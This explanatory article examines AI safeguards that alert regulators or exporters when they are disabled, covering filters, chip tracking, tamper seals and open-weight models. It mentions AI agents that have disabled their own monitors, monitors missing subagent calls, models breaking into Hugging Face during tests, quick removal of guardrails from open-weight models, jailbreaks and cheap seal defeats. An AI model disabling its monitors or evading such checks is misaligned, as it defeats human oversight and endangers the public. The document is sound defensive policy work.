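# AI Safeguards That Report Their Own Disabling to Outside Parties

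## What a self-reporting safeguard is

A self-reporting safeguard is a safety control whose removal or bypass alerts someone outside the organisation that runs it, such as a regulator, an auditor, the exporter that sold the equipment, a foreign government or the public. Many safety controls on artificial intelligence are run by the organisation they restrain, which can often loosen them without anyone else finding out. Reporting laws rely on that organisation to disclose the change afterwards. With a self-reporting safeguard, the operator (the organisation that runs the system and could disable the control) can still switch the control off, but the outside party is notified whether or not the operator chooses to disclose it.

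Suppose a company offers a hosted AI model, meaning that customers use it over the internet while the company keeps the model's weights on its own servers. The weights are billions of numbers, set by training, that make up most of the model and determine how it answers a request. A separate program, the safety filter, screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous material, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. The company then switches the filter off, perhaps because it slows the service or keeps blocking a large customer's harmless requests. Most customers notice no difference, and with an ordinary filter, neither does the regulator. With a self-reporting filter, the company's servers send the regulator a signed message every hour confirming that the filter is running. When the next message is missing or its contents have changed, the regulator learns that the filter is off without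 anyone at the company deciding to tell it.

The same idea applies to hardware. AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), carry out enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Developers wire thousands together in data centres to train and run models, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China. An American firm might sell 100,000 such chips to a cloud company in Southeast Asia under an export licence that names the data centre where they must stay. The risk is that the chips are diverted to a place or user the licence does not allow. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, found that neither exporters nor US officials had a reliable way of knowing who held the chips after export. It describes a smuggler who set up a shell company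 in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. A self-reporting design would alert the exporter or the licensing authority when the chips left the site, or when someone interfered with the parts that check their location.

The figure of 100,000 is realistic. Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring system from the leading AI chip designer Nvidia, already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

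### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Descriptions of secure hardware use several similar terms for what happens when someone interferes with a device. The terms refer to different properties, and a device can have one without having the others.

| Property | What interference leads to | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant | More cost and effort for the attacker | Nobody, if the attack succeeds |
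| Tamper-evident | A lasting mark | An inspector who comes and looks |
| Self-disabling | The device stops working | Whoever is using the device |
| Self-reporting | A notice goes out | A party outside the operator |

Standard terms for tamper protection only partly cover self-reporting safeguards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a measure "tamper-resistant" if it makes attacks too expensive for some relevant attackers but not all, and "tamper-proof" if no relevant attacker could defeat it. "Tamper-evident" measures don't prevent an attack but let an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. "Tamper-respondent" devices, which include self-disabling ones, react to an attack, for instance by deleting their cryptographic keys when someone opens the case. Some commercial security modules already do this, and researchers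 have looked at more destructive reactions, including a thin layer of reactive particles that would burn out the chip.

That list has no separate entry for self-reporting, although the engineering overlaps. A sensor that detects an opened case can trigger a message, the deletion of a key, or both.

Tamper evidence has to be found by an inspector, while a report reaches the outside party without one. If someone breaks a seal on a server in Malaysia, nobody elsewhere will know until an inspector visits, and by then the server and its seal may both be gone. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) still judged that tamper-evident chips could suffice where occasional physical inspections are possible. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further and argues that the right standard for governing AI hardware is tamper evidence, on the model of international nuclear inspection,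 rather than absolute tamper-proofing.

A self-reporting safeguard still needs to resist tampering. A chip typically proves its identity by signing messages with a secret key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who can read that key can load it onto a second chip, leave the second chip at the approved site to answer for the first, and move the first elsewhere. The recipient would then keep receiving valid messages about a chip that had left. This is arguably worse than receiving nothing, since the messages would discourage anyone from checking.

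### The parts of a design

Every self-reporting safeguard needs a control, a sensor, a channel that the operator cannot silently cut, a recipient, and a duty to respond.

The control is whatever the design protects, such as a safety filter or a check that keeps chips at their licensed site. Unless the design specifies the control, nobody can tell from a notice what the operator has lost or removed. The sensor detects when the control is gone. Without a sensor, the company could switch off its filter while the hourly messages continued as before.

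The channel carries the report to the outside party, and the operator must not be able to block it unnoticed. The operator owns the building, the power supply and usually the network, so it can always disconnect the channel, but a designer can make sure that the outside party can tell when this happens. Otherwise, the operator can block the report at its own firewall, and the regulator will take the silence to mean that everything is in order.

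Unless the notice goes to someone outside the operator, it is only an entry in a log that the operator keeps and can delete. The recipient also needs a duty to respond. Otherwise notices go unread, and operators eventually learn that they can disable the control without consequences. That duty is a matter of law and staffing, which may be why proposals that specify the cryptography in detail can leave it vague.

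### A notice is not a kill switch

A self-reporting safeguard sends outside parties a notice when it is disabled but does not stop the operator from acting, whereas a kill switch does. Policy debates often confuse the two, partly because the same secure hardware could support both.

The best-developed kill switch for AI chips is the offline licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used that up, it shuts down or slows until the operator obtains a new key. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, is a former physicist who has designed chips. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he planned legislation requiring rules for tracking chips, to confirm that they are where their licences allow, and separate rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Reuters reported that the second aim would be technically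 more complex.

False detections do much less harm when a safeguard sends a notice than when it shuts down the chip. Suppose each of the 100,000 exported chips wrongly detected tampering once in ten years, which would produce about 27 false detections a day. Sending notices would leave someone with 27 queries to resolve each day, while shutting down the chips would lose the operator 27 a day, possibly in the middle of training runs that depend on thousands of them working together. A shutdown mechanism is also a target for attack, since an intruder who gained control of it could halt legitimate work.

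A notice stops nothing by itself, which is the argument for a kill switch. O'Gara and colleagues, borrowing an earlier classification, distinguish attackers who will spend heavily but want to avoid being caught from attackers who are indifferent to discovery. A notice can deter the first group. A military laboratory that already has its smuggled chips belongs to the second, and a message to Washington would do little to deter it, but a chip that won't start might stop it. A notice and a kill switch can also work in sequence. CNAS, in its January 2024 report, presented operating licences as a remedy for when an owner turns out to have acquired a chip illegally or refuses a verification that the law requires. Under that arrangement, people receive the information first and can ask questions before deciding whether to cut off the chip.

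### Alarms and check-ins

A safeguard can signal in two ways. An alarm sends a message when something happens, such as the case opening, the filter process stopping, or the software changing. A check-in sends a signed message at fixed intervals for as long as the control is in place. A missing message, called a lapse, indicates that the control may no longer be in place.

An alarm is fast and specific, and it uses no resources while nothing is wrong. Its weakness is that the recipient takes silence to mean that all is well, so an operator can cut the channel and then disable the control without alerting anyone. Losing power also silences the alarm, and O'Gara and colleagues note that electronic protections may be suspended whenever the hardware has no power, including during shipment.

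With a check-in, a missing message is the warning, so an operator who cuts the cable triggers it. This is why a channel that the operator physically controls can be used at all. However, a missed message may mean a disabled filter, a power cut, routine maintenance or a broken undersea cable, and the recipient learns of the problem only when the next message is due. Some operators also keep their most sensitive clusters off the internet entirely for security, which makes it hard to send either a check-in or an alert.

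Location checks on chips are mostly a variant of the check-in in which the recipient starts the exchange. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the round-trip time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. An owner can slow the reply but gains little from doing so. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when the measurements cannot rule out a forbidden location, the regulator could assume the chip is in one. This rule makes the operator responsible for a poor signal, which the operator is usually best placed to fix, but it would also penalize honest operators with bad connections.

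A sensible design for the hosted model would probably use both an alarm if the filter stops and an hourly check-in in case someone has disabled the alarm.

### How the idea entered AI policy

The idea entered AI policy through export controls. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs those controls, invited proposals for technical features that might qualify a chip for an exemption. The CNAS report of January 2024 set out a detailed scheme in which every high-performance data-centre chip would carry a hardened security module. The module would block the chip from operating unless its software was current and, where required, its operating licence was valid. This was closer to a kill switch than to a notice, although the scheme also let chips prove to outsiders what software they were running. CNAS estimated that leading firms could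 achieve the necessary hardware security in 18 months to four years. Its second paper, published that December, put more emphasis on notice and named country-level location checks as a measure that firms could implement immediately.

Congress took up location first. On 15 May 2025, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chip firms to build in location verification before export (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,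 Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). By July 2026, lawmakers were moving to add three China-focused export measures to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was still under negotiation as part of the defence bill, with a final text due in December.

Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law, it may not produce a self-reporting safeguard. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms. One of them is periodic on-site audits, which don't notify anyone between visits.

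CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features a self-reporting safeguard needs, and that Google uses such features to verify remotely that chips in its own data centres are uncompromised. But Google is checking for intruders on hardware it owns. A self-reporting safeguard has to resist tampering by the owner, who has physical possession of the hardware and plenty of time, and most commercial security features are not designed for that.

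The closest system in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to run the software. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, and described the tool as deployed, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cautions that the tool is not a remote shutdown system and adds that Nvidia had given no start date for the requirement. Whether Fleet Intelligence is a self-reporting safeguard depends on what happens when a customer removes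 it. If Nvidia treats the missing reports as a lapse and has to follow up, all five parts are present. Otherwise, it is a monitoring tool that works only as long as the customer cooperates.

The rest is still at the proposal stage. Protective enclosures that react to tampering have had little testing on chips as large and hot as those used for AI. An offline licence would need on-chip metering to count the work a chip has done, and Ansari classes this metering as still requiring research and development. The hosted model with a filter that reports its own removal to a regulator is hypothetical, and the Chip Security Act would not change that because it deals only with exported hardware.

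## Choosing the control and defining what counts as disabling it

A designer has to choose the control before the sensor or the channel, because some controls can report their own loss and others cannot. The work starts with a list of every safety control on the system, including those that other teams run. For each one, the designer then asks:

1. Who is able to disable it?
2. What lawful reasons might they have?
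3. What sign of the change would reach anyone outside the organisation?
4. Once the control is gone, does anything remain that could send a notice?

Lawful reasons for disabling a control matter because they determine how many notices will have an innocent explanation. If staff switch a control off every week for maintenance, the recipient will get far more queries from it than from a control that nobody has a reason to touch.

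The table lists answers to these questions for five common controls. Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it declines dangerous requests, whereas a filter is separate from the weights. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers use agents for their own work and run monitors, often other AI models, that read the agents' activity and flag harmful actions. Developers also keep unrestricted versions of their models, with few or no safeguards, mainly for testing.

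| Control | Who can disable it | Lawful reasons | Outward sign | What could still send a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter on a hosted model | The operator's engineers | Maintenance, too many harmless requests blocked, safety testing | Fewer refusals, which most users won't notice | The server that ran the filter |
| Refusal training inside the weights | Anyone who holds a copy of the weights | Research, safety testing, specialist uses | Different answers | The server, if the model is hosted; nothing, if someone has downloaded it |
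| Monitors on internal AI agents | The developer's staff and, in some recorded cases, the agents | Cost, testing, faulty alerts | None | The monitoring system, if it reports what it covers |
| Limits on access to unrestricted versions | Staff who grant access | Outside safety testing, vetted security work | None | The system that issues the accounts |
| Chip location checks | The owner of the chips | Repair, a licensed move, keeping a site offline | A late or missing reply | The chip while it has power and a connection; otherwise the server waiting for its reply |

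The hosted filter is probably the easiest of these controls to build a notice for, because the operator's server keeps running after the filter stops. The server can then report the change, provided the designer can prevent the operator from faking the report.

Disabling is harder to define for monitors on internal agents, because a monitor can work perfectly and still not cover the activity that matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. In March 2026 a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing some of the internal monitors at the AI company Anthropic and found that they missed every call to a subagent, a helper that an agent starts to do part of its work. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, yet its monitors of model reasoning did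 not run on the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that distributes AI models. Nobody had switched those monitors off, so a notice triggered by switching them off would never have gone out. A definition for monitors therefore has to start from a register of the activity they must cover, and treat any uncovered activity as a disabling event.

Access limits belong on the list because anyone who can use a version of the model without the filter can bypass it. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, as the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos, with added guardrails that divert high-risk security queries to a safer fallback. Someone with a Mythos account does not need to disable Fable's filter. As Charnock and colleagues note, outside evaluators also sometimes receive versions without guardrails.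 They need these versions to find out what a model can do. A sensible trigger might be the number of accounts with such access rising above a registered figure.

### Too narrow or too broad

Someone then has to write down which changes to the control count as disabling it. This is the hardest part to draft because AI companies change their safeguards constantly, mostly for good reasons.

A narrow definition, such as "the filter is switched off", is easy to apply but misses changes that weaken the filter but leave it on. Filters typically score each request for danger and block those above a threshold. An operator can raise the threshold until the filter blocks almost nothing, or exempt one customer, language or product from screening. Such settings are in everyday use. Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution.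 It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and a company can shrink a margin just as easily.

A broad definition, such as "any change to the filter", covers every software update. Even "any change that makes the filter block less" is too broad. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate biologists, and later revised those safeguards. Under either definition, that overdue correction would have been reported to the regulator as a disabling event.

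Commercial security software gives some idea of what broad rules produce. Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, sells a product that reads the activity logs of a customer's Amazon or Microsoft cloud account and raises an alert when someone changes the safeguards on an AI model. Its documentation page, *AI safeguards were modified*, rates the event "Informational", or "Low" if the change is unusual, and advises investigators to check which filters changed and which models they affected. The rating is reasonable because the product alerts on every change, and most changes are presumably routine. The page also lists a five-day period for removing duplicate alerts, which means fewer repeat alerts for the security team but could hide a filter that someone loosens a little each day.

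So the sensor for a hosted filter already exists as an ordinary product, but it alerts only the customer, which for a self-reporting safeguard is the operator. Sending the same alerts to a regulator would be technically simple, but most would be about harmless changes, and the regulator would have no way to tell which ones mattered.

The closest legal model for a better definition is in the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have them assessed before sale. A later "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE proposes that regulators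 publish a list of the kinds of change that can matter, including reconfigured input or output filters, replaced guardrails and altered safety thresholds.

This test compares the system with a fixed baseline rather than with the previous version, and it lets the provider declare routine changes in advance. Both features would suit a self-reporting safeguard. However, the provider has a large say in the baseline. As CERRE points out, providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. An operator that declared every conceivable loosening in advance would never have to report one, so the recipient of the reports should have to agree to the baseline. The EU test is also largely untried for AI, because the high-risk rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

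### A sample definition for a hosted filter

A workable definition for the company in the earlier example might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

> A disabling event occurs when:
>
> (a) any request to the registered service reaches the model without passing through the registered filter;
>
> (b) the service blocks less than 95% of the dangerous requests in the recipient's current test set; or
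>
> (c) the operator releases the model's weights.
>
> Paragraph (a) does not apply to accounts listed in the register of safety tests, or to up to 12 hours of maintenance in any quarter that the operator announces at least 48 hours ahead.

Paragraph (a) covers both removing the filter and exempting customers from it. If the company stops screening one large customer's requests, it has to report this even if it still screens everyone else's. A crash need not cause a notice, because a well-built service stops answering when its filter fails. The company can't announce an urgent Sunday-night repair 48 hours ahead, so it has to either take the service offline or accept that a notice will go out and explain it on Monday. The quarterly limit prevents an operator from announcing maintenance every night.

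Paragraph (b) sets a measurable floor, which catches gradual weakening. Suppose the filter starts by blocking 97% of the test requests and loses half a percentage point with each monthly update. A rule that compared each version with the previous one would never produce a notice, because no single update looks like disabling. Under a fixed floor, the fifth update counts as a disabling event because it takes the filter to 94.5%, below the floor. The company can still stop blocking harmless requests. A revision like Anthropic's for biology would not trigger a notice as long as the filter still caught the dangerous requests.

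CERRE supports performance thresholds where feasible, provided they don't favour a particular technology. Paragraph (b) meets that condition because its threshold applies to the result, however the filter works. But operators don't always have the required figure. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic occasionally updates the filters in its internal monitoring without checking the effect on recall, the share of harmful behaviour the system catches.

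The recipient has to keep the test set secret and refresh it, or the company could tune the filter to those requests and let others through. Writing realistic requests about pathogens takes expertise that few regulators have, and the collection would need protection. With 1,000 test requests, a filter that blocks 95% of such requests would fall below the 95% floor by chance in nearly half of all tests, so the company would have to aim a couple of percentage points higher.

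The test has to cover the whole service, not only the filter. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that links four AI systems from different vendors. One vendor updates its system for scoring patients' risk before surgery, under a plan it declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But a downstream ward alarm was set up for the old scores, and it may now perform worse although nobody has changed it. A filter can degrade in the same way when the operator replaces the model behind it with one that phrases dangerous answers differently. The recipient should therefore repeat the test every time the model changes.

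Exceptions for safety testing are necessary, because testers often need to see what a model does without its filter, but they are also the easiest part of the definition to abuse. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. CERRE describes how companies often test new versions by routing randomly chosen users to them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies a similar problem inside companies, where the blurred line between exempt research and regulated deployment can keep obligations from applying to systems in daily use. A blanket exception for "research" would have the same effect here. Each entry in the register should name the accounts, the model version and an end date, and the recipient should be able to see how often the operator renews it.

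The definition does not count a single user's jailbreak, or trick to get past the filter, as disabling the control. The control is still in place when this happens, and a notice for each jailbreak would overwhelm the recipient. A severe jailbreak that the operator leaves unfixed could count, however. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 that grades cybersecurity jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to turn into an attack and how easy they are to find. A drafter could use such a scale to count any jailbreak rated 3 or above that stays open for more than a few days. At present the developer would be grading its own failures, so the recipient would need the right to check the rating.

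### Open-weight models

Paragraph (c) is in the definition because a self-reporting filter stops being useful once the weights are public. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, and the strongest such models are not far behind the best hosted ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, soon after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

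Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model now takes little skill. The Financial Times stripped them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The developer of the free tool it used said that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it, that these had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Those figures are his own, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, separately found that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels indicating that their guardrails had been removed. He also reports that when Anthropic tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with its restrictions removed, the model complied with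 every harmful request.

Google responded that this is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Researchers have tried to train refusals that are harder to remove, with limited success so far. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the best such methods withstand several hundred steps of hostile retraining, which is very little.

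Easy removal would matter less if it triggered a notice, but a downloaded model has no way to send one by itself. The weights do nothing until a program loads them, and the user chooses that program. A developer can supply one with a filter and a reporting function, but the user can delete both or run the model on a computer with no internet connection. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe external safety tools as trivial for such users to disable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, which has an interest in open release, co-wrote the framework.

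Check-ins don't solve this, because a missing message is only informative if the recipient knows it should have arrived, and nobody has a list of the copies. The developer can't undo the release either. Casper and colleagues point out that when a 2025 update made the hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the earlier version, but it could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. Many users also benefit from the missing channel, since they choose open weights to keep sensitive data on their own machines.

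One reply is to govern the hardware that runs the model instead of the model itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes that AI chips keep signed records of large training runs and check in periodically with an oversight authority, and that chips that miss a check-in lose some capability. The argument is strongest for the largest models, which few people can run at home. But Gomes concedes that older chips without these features will stay in use for years and that some sites will remain offline. Smaller models already run on consumer machines. A more basic problem is that removing safeguards takes so little computing power that it would fall far below any threshold for recording a training run. A chip could instead report exactly which weights it had loaded, which would reveal an altered model. But this would also flag every hospital or university that had adapted a model for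 its own language or records, so the definition of disabling would again be too broad.

The other reply is to rely on hosting. Tse and colleagues regard the platforms that distribute models, and the companies that deploy them, as the main remaining place for checks on users. Platforms can see what people upload, but enforcement is inconsistent. Stokel-Walker reports that in October Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking, but left up other altered models from the same account. Tse and colleagues also note that restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. A platform could tell a regulator that an altered model had appeared, but not who was running it after download.

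Cloud companies that run open-weight models for paying customers are better placed to report, because the filter sits on the company's server and could report its own removal just as it would for a closed model. But no rule requires the filter, and a company that never registers one has nothing to report when it leaves it out. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) describes a start-up, Abliteration, that released a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals within weeks of the original. It adds that the voluntary US framework for checking models before release does not cover open models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards.

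The developer controls every copy of a model until it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then to customers over the internet, and finally as public weights. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, though critics told Baptista and Chen that such protections become harder to enforce after download. A self-reporting filter could have operated throughout the hosted stages. Publishing the weights would then have triggered a final notice under paragraph (c). A drafter would do well to require that notice some weeks before publication, while the recipient can still ask how the model behaves without its safeguards.

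## Detecting the disabling: seals, enclosures and attestation

With the definition written, the designer needs a sensor that can detect the events in it. An operator can get around a control physically, such as by opening a server and replacing a part, or in software, such as by loading a filter with a looser threshold. Seals and protective enclosures reveal physical interference. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying exactly which software is running, reveals changes to the software. A safeguard usually needs both, because attestation depends on a secret key inside the hardware, and someone who can open the hardware without leaving a trace may be able to get the key.

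### What a seal records

Seals are the oldest of these sensors. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) distinguishes them from locks, which delay intruders, and burglar alarms, which alert someone immediately. Most seals break easily but are supposed to be hard to repair, so that someone who checks the container later can see that it has been opened.

An inspector will notice at the next visit if an intruder has torn off a seal. The more serious threat is an intruder who removes the seal and puts it back, or fits a new one of the same type. Each seal therefore needs a unique identity. The inspector records the serial number when fitting the seal and checks it at the next visit. A missing seal or a wrong number means that someone has been inside.

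Forgers can copy serial numbers, so high-security users add a mark that is harder to reproduce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has for decades used a small metal cap seal with both a number and a unique marking. Inspectors record the marking before they attach the seal, and later return it to headquarters to check that it is intact and genuine. The method is sturdy but slow, since nobody knows the result until the seal reaches the laboratory. A newer seal has a unique etched surface pattern that inspectors read on site with a special device, according to NEI Magazine. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes it as gradually replacing the metal cap seal.

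Even a seal with a good identity helps only if the person inspecting it can recognize tampering and counterfeits. Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference to pick out which food and drug packages had been opened. An undergraduate had done the tampering quickly with ordinary tools, and the experts did no better than chance. In another test, volunteers compared genuine and counterfeit impressions of ancient-style clay seals. They were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they also called too many of the genuine ones fake. The counterfeits were between 7 and 10 percent smaller than the originals, which is visible side by side but easy to miss otherwise. Johnston notes that modern inspectors rarely get a genuine seal to compare against, though providing one would be cheap.

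Electronic seals reduce the need for a visit. One common type sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fibre and registers a break if the light does not come back. If the seal has a network connection, someone in another country can read its status. The IAEA has installed its newest electronic seal at eight facilities in four countries and finished designing a wireless version in 2024. It says remote data collection, cameras and unattended monitors helped it keep track of nuclear material at sites its inspectors had difficulty reaching, particularly in Ukraine.

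The IAEA puts the availability of its electronic seals and other monitoring systems at above 99.9%. That figure is based on equipment failures as a share of uses, so it doesn't measure how well a seal resists attempts to defeat it.

Remote reading also has a drawback for self-reporting safeguards. Johnston found that inspectors of electronic seals often rely too much on the reader, accepting any seal it passes even when the seal shows obvious signs of tampering. An inspector on site can still examine the seal, but a regulator who receives a signed message from a data centre abroad has only the reading.

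### How seals have performed in tests

Roger Johnston's team ran the most thorough public tests of seals, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory. The team counted a seal as defeated if they could reach what it protected without leaving evidence that the usual inspection would find. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reported on 94 designs in 1996, and the 2006 article covers 244. Argonne's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* gives further figures for the 244.

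| | 1996 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Designs studied | 94 | 244 |
| Designs defeated | 94 | 244 |
| Different attacks demonstrated | 132 | 393 |
| Mean time per attack | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Median time | Not given | 43 seconds |
| Mean cost of a first attack | $56 | $78 |
| Median cost | Not given | $5 |
| Extra attack time per extra dollar of seal price | Under 1 second | 0.3 seconds |

The 244 seals ranged from plastic straps to electronic devices, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. About half were in use for critical applications, including 46 for nuclear safeguards. None required a sophisticated attack to defeat. Once the team had bought its tools, the median cost of attacking another seal of the same kind was five cents.

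These times somewhat understate the difficulty of an attack. They are for one well-practised person, and Johnston says that becoming proficient often took much longer than thinking of the attack. An intruder in a guarded data centre would also have less freedom than a researcher at a bench. But an operator tampering with its own servers can buy sample seals, practise for months and choose when to act.

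The results also support improving inspection rather than abandoning seals. About 60% of the attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, most of them changes to how people install and check the seal. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, found that users almost never make such changes. A designer with a fixed budget would therefore probably do better to spend it on training inspectors than on a more expensive seal. The tests are about two decades old and predate the IAEA's latest seals.

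Johnston traces much of the weakness to how conventional seals store evidence. A conventional seal detects an intrusion well enough, but must then keep the evidence until someone inspects it, and in the meantime the intruder can hide or erase the evidence or replace the whole seal. His team proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds a secret indicating that nobody has been inside and erases it the moment it detects an intrusion. The intruder then has no evidence to hide and would have to recreate the erased secret. If the secret is four bytes long, a guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right.

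The same device also shows whether inspectors have checked the seal, because they must report the secret to headquarters and can learn it only by looking. Johnston's team built one prototype for less than $8 in parts. Someone other than the makers should test these seals, since the makers are the same people who had defeated other makers' seals.

The sensor for an AI safeguard can work like an anti-evidence seal. If interference erases the key that signs the check-ins, the operator has no evidence to delete and cannot sign the next one.

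### Who inspects the seal

New Jersey's voting machines are an example of sealed equipment whose holder was also in charge of the seals. In a lawsuit over the machines, Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel testified that someone could replace the chips holding the vote-counting software. The state responded by adding tape, a wire seal and a security screw cap to the existing plastic strap for the November 2008 election. Appel bought samples, starting at about 50 cents each, and defeated every type after about a day of experiments, as he recounts in CITP Blog's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*.

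The state then changed its seals again during the trial, proposing six kinds in nine places on each machine. According to the judge's summary, quoted in CITP Blog's *Seals on NJ voting machines, March 2009* (2011), Johnston testified that he had never seen more than three seals on anything, even in nuclear safeguards. He thought that so many would reduce security because inspectors could not pay proper attention to each. He also demonstrated in court that all the proposed seals could still be defeated.

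Johnston's main advice was to look at the whole protocol, including how an organisation buys, stores, numbers, fits, checks and destroys its seals, and how it trains the people involved. CITP Blog's *What an expert on seals has to say* gives an estimate of more than $100,000 per election for inspecting the seals on 10,000 machines, excluding training. That is around $10 a machine, which was a lot for a county election office but would be very little for an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. For chips, the bigger expense would be getting independent inspectors into data centres in other countries.

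In *Why seals can't secure elections* (CITP Blog, 2011), Appel argues that the public and the losing candidates need the assurance a seal provides, yet the officials who hold the machines also choose the seals and hire the inspectors. A corrupt official could hire corrupt inspectors or fail to train honest ones. Appel contrasts this with the practice of the 1890s, when witnesses from every party watched the ballot box all day and no seal was necessary.

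Appel and Johnston were both witnesses for the plaintiffs, but their evidence persuaded the judge, who made seal protocols a prominent part of her remedy. This doesn't seem to have helped much. In *Studies of Voting Technology*, Appel calls the state's protocols "not at all effective" and says he learned, when a 2011 primary went wrong in one county, that the state had not effectively carried out the court's security measures.

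An AI company that checked the seals on its own servers would have the same conflict of interest. The people who fit and inspect the seals should therefore work for the recipient or for someone the recipient chooses, and the recipient should keep the reference photographs and serial numbers.

### An enclosure around the chip

A seal on a server door leaves a lot of equipment behind it unprotected. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) wrote for the British research agency ARIA, proposes putting the sensor and the seal much closer to the chip. The two-part proposal, called flexHEG, is meant to let an AI developer prove claims about how it has used its chips, such as how much computation went into a training run, without handing over the model or the data.

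The guarantee processor is a small, separate processor that monitors the AI chip's activity and checks it against agreed rules. It could read the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic or power use. Some of these are easier to fake than others, so Petrie and Aarne favour a design in which all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through a component that the guarantee processor can read. They suggest adapting the network card, which is already on that path and which data centres can replace. The checks happen on the device, and only a signed certificate needs to leave it. Because the guarantee processor is much simpler than an AI chip, its makers could publish the design for outsiders to inspect without revealing the chipmaker's secrets.

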